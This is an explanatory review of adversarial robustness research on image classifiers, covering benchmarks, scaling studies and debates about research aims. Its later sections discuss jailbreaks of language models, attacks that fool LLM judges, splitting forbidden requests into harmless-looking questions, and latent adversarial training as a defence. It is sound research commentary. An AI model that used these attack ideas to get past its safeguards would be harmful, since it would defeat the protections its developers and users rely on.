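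The second figure matters because AutoAttack's four fixed attacks can't replace an adaptive one. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, and they conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". A high AutoAttack score is therefore fairly good evidence that a network is robust if it differs from an ordinary one only in its training. The score is weaker evidence for a defence with unusual components, which may hide gradients in ways the attacks don't handle.

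Some researchers look for further evidence in the path an attack takes, such as how steadily the loss rises. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded twenty-step PGD attacks on 3,000 correctly classified clothing images per model. Adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and similarly stable gradients. The number of steps before the first error distinguished them better. The experiment used one small network design and simple images, so it is only weak evidence about larger models.

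### Robust accuracy and its cost in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most thorough recent account of the leaderboard, compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, by Amini and colleagues, correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack with an l_infinity budget of 8/255. In 2017, the network of Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% under a weaker attack. Robust accuracy has risen a great deal since then, but the best model still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack. All the CIFAR-10 models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier, which suggests that progress on this benchmark has slowed or that researchers have lost interest in it.

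The table gives the averages for each part of the leaderboard. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The last two columns show how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust models lose compared with the best ordinary model and with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

| Images and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss against best ordinary model | Loss against similar design |
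|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l_infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, l_infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

Comparing each robust model with an ordinary model of similar design is fairer than comparing it with the best ordinary models, which also benefit from better architectures, but it is still approximate. For about half of the models, Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related network, and some of the ordinary ImageNet networks were trained with older recipes, which makes the accuracy loss look smaller. Only two robust models in the collection beat their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points.

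The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.7% accuracy on clean images, compared with 87.5% for all 98 models. Robustness and clean accuracy have thus improved together as methods developed, although the leading robust model is still less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.5%. In 20 independent tries, the test-set attack would have a 73% chance of succeeding at least once against the leading robust model and about a 10% chance against the best ordinary model.

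### How far scaling could go

The theoretical work suggested that robust networks need more data and more parameters. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much either helps. They adversarially trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, produced by image generators of varying quality. They then fitted the results with a formula of the kind that researchers use for language models:

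$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

L is a loss that combines performance on clean and attacked images, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that would remain however large they became. B and E also depend on how realistic the artificial images are.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to decide how to divide computation between the size of the network and the amount of data. When the artificial images are good, the network and the dataset should grow at roughly the same rate, but when they are poor, extra images help less and more of the computation should go into a larger network. With this approach, they surpassed the previous record using 20% less computation to train the model and 70% less to run it. Their best model trained on 300 million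 images and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, about three points above the earlier best.

Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Their best model used a little over 10²¹, so the forecast extends far beyond anything they measured, and a better training method could change it. They see this as a reason to look for more efficient algorithms and architectures rather than relying on scale.

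They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimated that people would also reach only about 90% accuracy on the attacked test set, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. In one case, people disagreed with the label "horse" after the attack. The earlier experiments by Sharif and colleagues had left open whether a budget of 8/255 was small enough to preserve what people see. This estimate suggests that the budget is too large for about one CIFAR-10 image in ten, at least when the attacker designs the perturbation using a very robust network.

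If so, up to two fifths of the images that their best model gets wrong under attack may no longer match the label the model is supposed to give. This estimate is uncertain because people in the study by Sharif and colleagues labelled only 91 to 93% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Some of their errors on attacked images may therefore come from the small size of the pictures rather than the attack.

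A network could exceed the human figure and score above 90% by using patterns that survive the perturbation but that people ignore, as the digit classifiers with invariance errors did. The benchmark would then count labels as correct that people reject. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the attacks need to change so that they produce only images that still match their labels.

### Three motives for testing against an adversary

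In 2019, Carlini and colleagues named three common motives for studying adversarial robustness. Some researchers want to stop attackers, some want to know how a system behaves in the worst case, and some want to measure progress towards human abilities. Carlini and colleagues add that a study's motive should determine its method. For example, protecting a spam filter from attackers requires different tests from finding out how badly a self-driving car's vision can fail.

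The earlier analysis of attackers largely covers the security motive. Another reason for worst-case testing is that rare failures are hard to find by chance. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An adversary searches for failures directly. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a strong adversary can't make the system fail, random events are unlikely to either.

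The formula that Ford and colleagues used for noise shows how an attack can find errors that random testing would probably miss. Suppose that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affects every value in an image, and that the decision boundary is flat. If the nearest error is at an l_2 distance of 0.5, about three in ten million noisy copies will cross the boundary. A million random trials would probably find none of them, but an attack could find the error in seconds.

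The argument applies only to the kinds of change the adversary can search over. A model that passes a norm-ball test may still fail on a fallen sign or a picture with a line across it. A failed test is also hard to interpret, since in this example it would correspond to an extremely low error rate under noise. Worst-case robustness is therefore a demanding standard for reliability under noise, and a developer may reasonably decide that a system doesn't need to meet it.

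On the third motive, Carlini and colleagues note that networks matched or beat people on several tasks but lost most of their accuracy under perturbations that people barely notice. This suggested to them that networks and people reach decisions in fundamentally different ways, and that robustness could measure progress separately from ordinary accuracy. Comparisons with human vision give this some support, but also show how hard it is to test people and networks on equal terms. On CIFAR-10, robustness also stops being a useful measure near the point where people reject the labels.

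### A toy problem and a minimal requirement

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the norm-ball test with a more modest aim. According to Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, the three meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solving it would help with other problems. The test was attractive because it lets researchers evaluate a model on images outside any dataset without asking people to label them. If a small enough change never alters what a picture shows, every image in the ball has the same label as the photograph at its centre. The ball covers only a tiny fraction of possible images, but Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an easy automatic way to evaluate a model on the rest.

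Mangal and colleagues see this robustness as a minimal requirement with wider benefits. They argue that an adversarial perturbation is meaningless by design, so a network that changes its answer because of one must have learned an unsound concept. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this description, but those in the relabelling experiment contained patterns that predict the label.

Researchers list benefits that include better transfer learning, easier interpretation, and help with detecting unfamiliar inputs, understanding what a network has memorised and stabilising image generators. Many of these results, including those on transfer learning, show that robust models do well at a task but not that robustness is the cause. A developer who wants one of these benefits could also aim for it directly.

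Mangal and colleagues argue that scale alone won't make models robust, because adversarial examples are by design unlike the natural inputs that larger datasets supply, and because the largest models at the time were still vulnerable to them. The scaling study also found that size alone isn't enough, though it helps when combined with adversarial training.

### Declaring the aim

Gilmer and colleagues think much of the confusion would disappear if researchers presented their work on small perturbations as machine learning rather than security. An error that an attacker finds by optimisation is still an error, they write, and worth removing if possible. Papers presented this way wouldn't need to invent an attacker, but they would have to show what the work contributes to learning, such as better accuracy on other unusual inputs.

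Seven years later, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave similar advice for language model research in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They accept two reasons for studying attacks, finding real security weaknesses and advancing scientific understanding, and want researchers to state which reason each paper serves. A security paper can be valuable even without a precise definition of harm, as long as the harm is clear and immediate. A scientific paper should choose a formal, well-defined subproblem, and they give norm-bounded perturbations as the example to follow.

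They support this by comparing the old problem with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce content its developer has forbidden. In the image problem, an attack succeeds if the label changes. The budget limits the attacker, and gradient search finds better attacks than a person could. For jailbreaks, there is no agreed definition of harmful content and no natural limit on what the attacker may write. Researchers often ask another language model to judge the answers, and an attack can fool the judge as well. Gradient search works poorly on text, and in the studies that Rando and colleagues cite, people found stronger attacks than programs did. Developers may change a commercial model without notice, so others can't repeat an experiment on it.

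Rando and colleagues conclude that if researchers can't make progress on carefully scoped problems, they have little hope of solving vaguer ones. This is a plausible warning, but it doesn't strictly follow. Resisting every point in a norm ball can be harder than resisting a real attacker, so a defense that fails on the toy problem may still work in practice. Rando and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that a language model's task might be easier because it only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, while a classifier must output "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat. They reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, and that earlier attempts to detect adversarial images from a network's internal activity also failed.

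Rando and colleagues report that others told them the field is finally working on real problems and has to give up neat definitions to do so. They note that researchers could have defined toy problems for language models, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length, but have mostly chosen not to.

### Norm balls inside language models

One method has already carried over from images to language models. An attacker can't change a word by a small fraction, so PGD doesn't apply directly to text. But a language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, which pass from layer to layer and can change by any amount. In latent adversarial training, the adversary perturbs these activations instead of the text. If h(x) stands for the activations that a text x produces at some layer, and y for the desired response, the aim has the same form as before:

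$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, h(x)+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The trainer searches for a small change to the activations that makes the desired response least likely and then updates the model to give that response anyway. Researchers hope that very different attacks produce similar disturbances inside the model, so that this training would protect against many of them, including some that nobody has thought of.

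Casper and colleagues proposed the method in 2024 as a defence against failures developers haven't foreseen. That year, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that it makes language models more robust to persistent harmful behaviours. These results partly support Goodfellow's hope, because a technique from the toy problem proved useful for a problem with no natural norm ball.

They don't show that the guarantee carried over. Nobody knows which activations an attacker can produce by choosing words. Some points in the ball may correspond to no possible text, while an ordinary rewording may move the activations well outside it. The norm-ball threat model is therefore both too strong and too weak, as it is for images. Rando and colleagues group latent adversarial training with other defences whose security nobody can yet formally analyse or quantify, and they note that the original evaluations of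 some of these defences overstated robustness. A measured improvement therefore depends on the attacks the researchers tried, as it did for the image defences.

The methods also apply more directly to other kinds of perturbation, as in the extension of randomised smoothing to rotations. The way researchers test defences may be the most widely useful part of this work. Carlini and colleagues tell designers to assume that the attacker knows the defence and to try as hard as possible to break it themselves, and neither rule depends on a norm.

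### Objections to continuing

Gilmer and colleagues object that the toy problem hasn't done what Goodfellow wanted, because the best solutions essentially optimise the test score directly and the resulting models don't generalise to other kinds of attack. The experiments with rotations, lines and altered backgrounds support this. Defenders of the research can answer that adversarial training has had effects nobody trained for, such as more readable gradients and metamers that people can recognise. That is a good reply if the aim is to understand networks, but it doesn't help someone who wanted a defence. A higher benchmark score also doesn't guarantee more such effects.

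The work has also used time and money that could have gone elsewhere. Mangal and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 8,000 papers on adversarial robustness by 2024. They conclude that the problem deserves these resources, mainly because of the benefits described above, even though companies deploy vulnerable models anyway and few use certified defences. Carlini also still believes in the research, but he writes that there was no new deep lesson in how the thirteen defences broke. This strengthens the objection, because papers that fail for a known reason add little to either security or science. Rando and colleagues, who include Carlini, warn that another decade of work on language models could end the same way.

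Nobody has measured what the same researchers would have achieved on other problems, and the total number of papers is a poor guide to it. That total includes papers on attacks, theory and what networks learn, as well as failed defences, and the case for stopping one kind of work may not apply to another.

Researchers probably kept working on the norm ball partly because it was convenient. Gilmer and colleagues say the large number of papers shows how much easier follow-up work is when a problem has rules anyone can score against. Rando and colleagues agree that most research stayed on this narrow problem and studied unrestricted attacks much less. Reviewers may have made this worse. According to Carlini, conferences favoured defences that claimed high accuracy under every threat model and rejected good papers with more limited claims, although computer security researchers normally set a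 realistic and perhaps narrow threat model.

The same convenience let researchers catch the mistakes. Carlini and colleagues stress that a claim about robustness must be falsifiable, which requires a stated threat model. Others could publicly disprove the claims made for the 31 defences because the designers had stated them precisely. A vaguer claim to resist realistic attackers would have been harder to test.

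Gilmer and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy on families of content-preserving changes held out of training, instead of relying on a single l_p ball. Random changes from such a family are easy to generate, so a designer can't inflate the score by hiding gradients. They warn that a good score wouldn't mean a model could withstand an attacker, who can search for the worst change in a family instead of drawing one at random.
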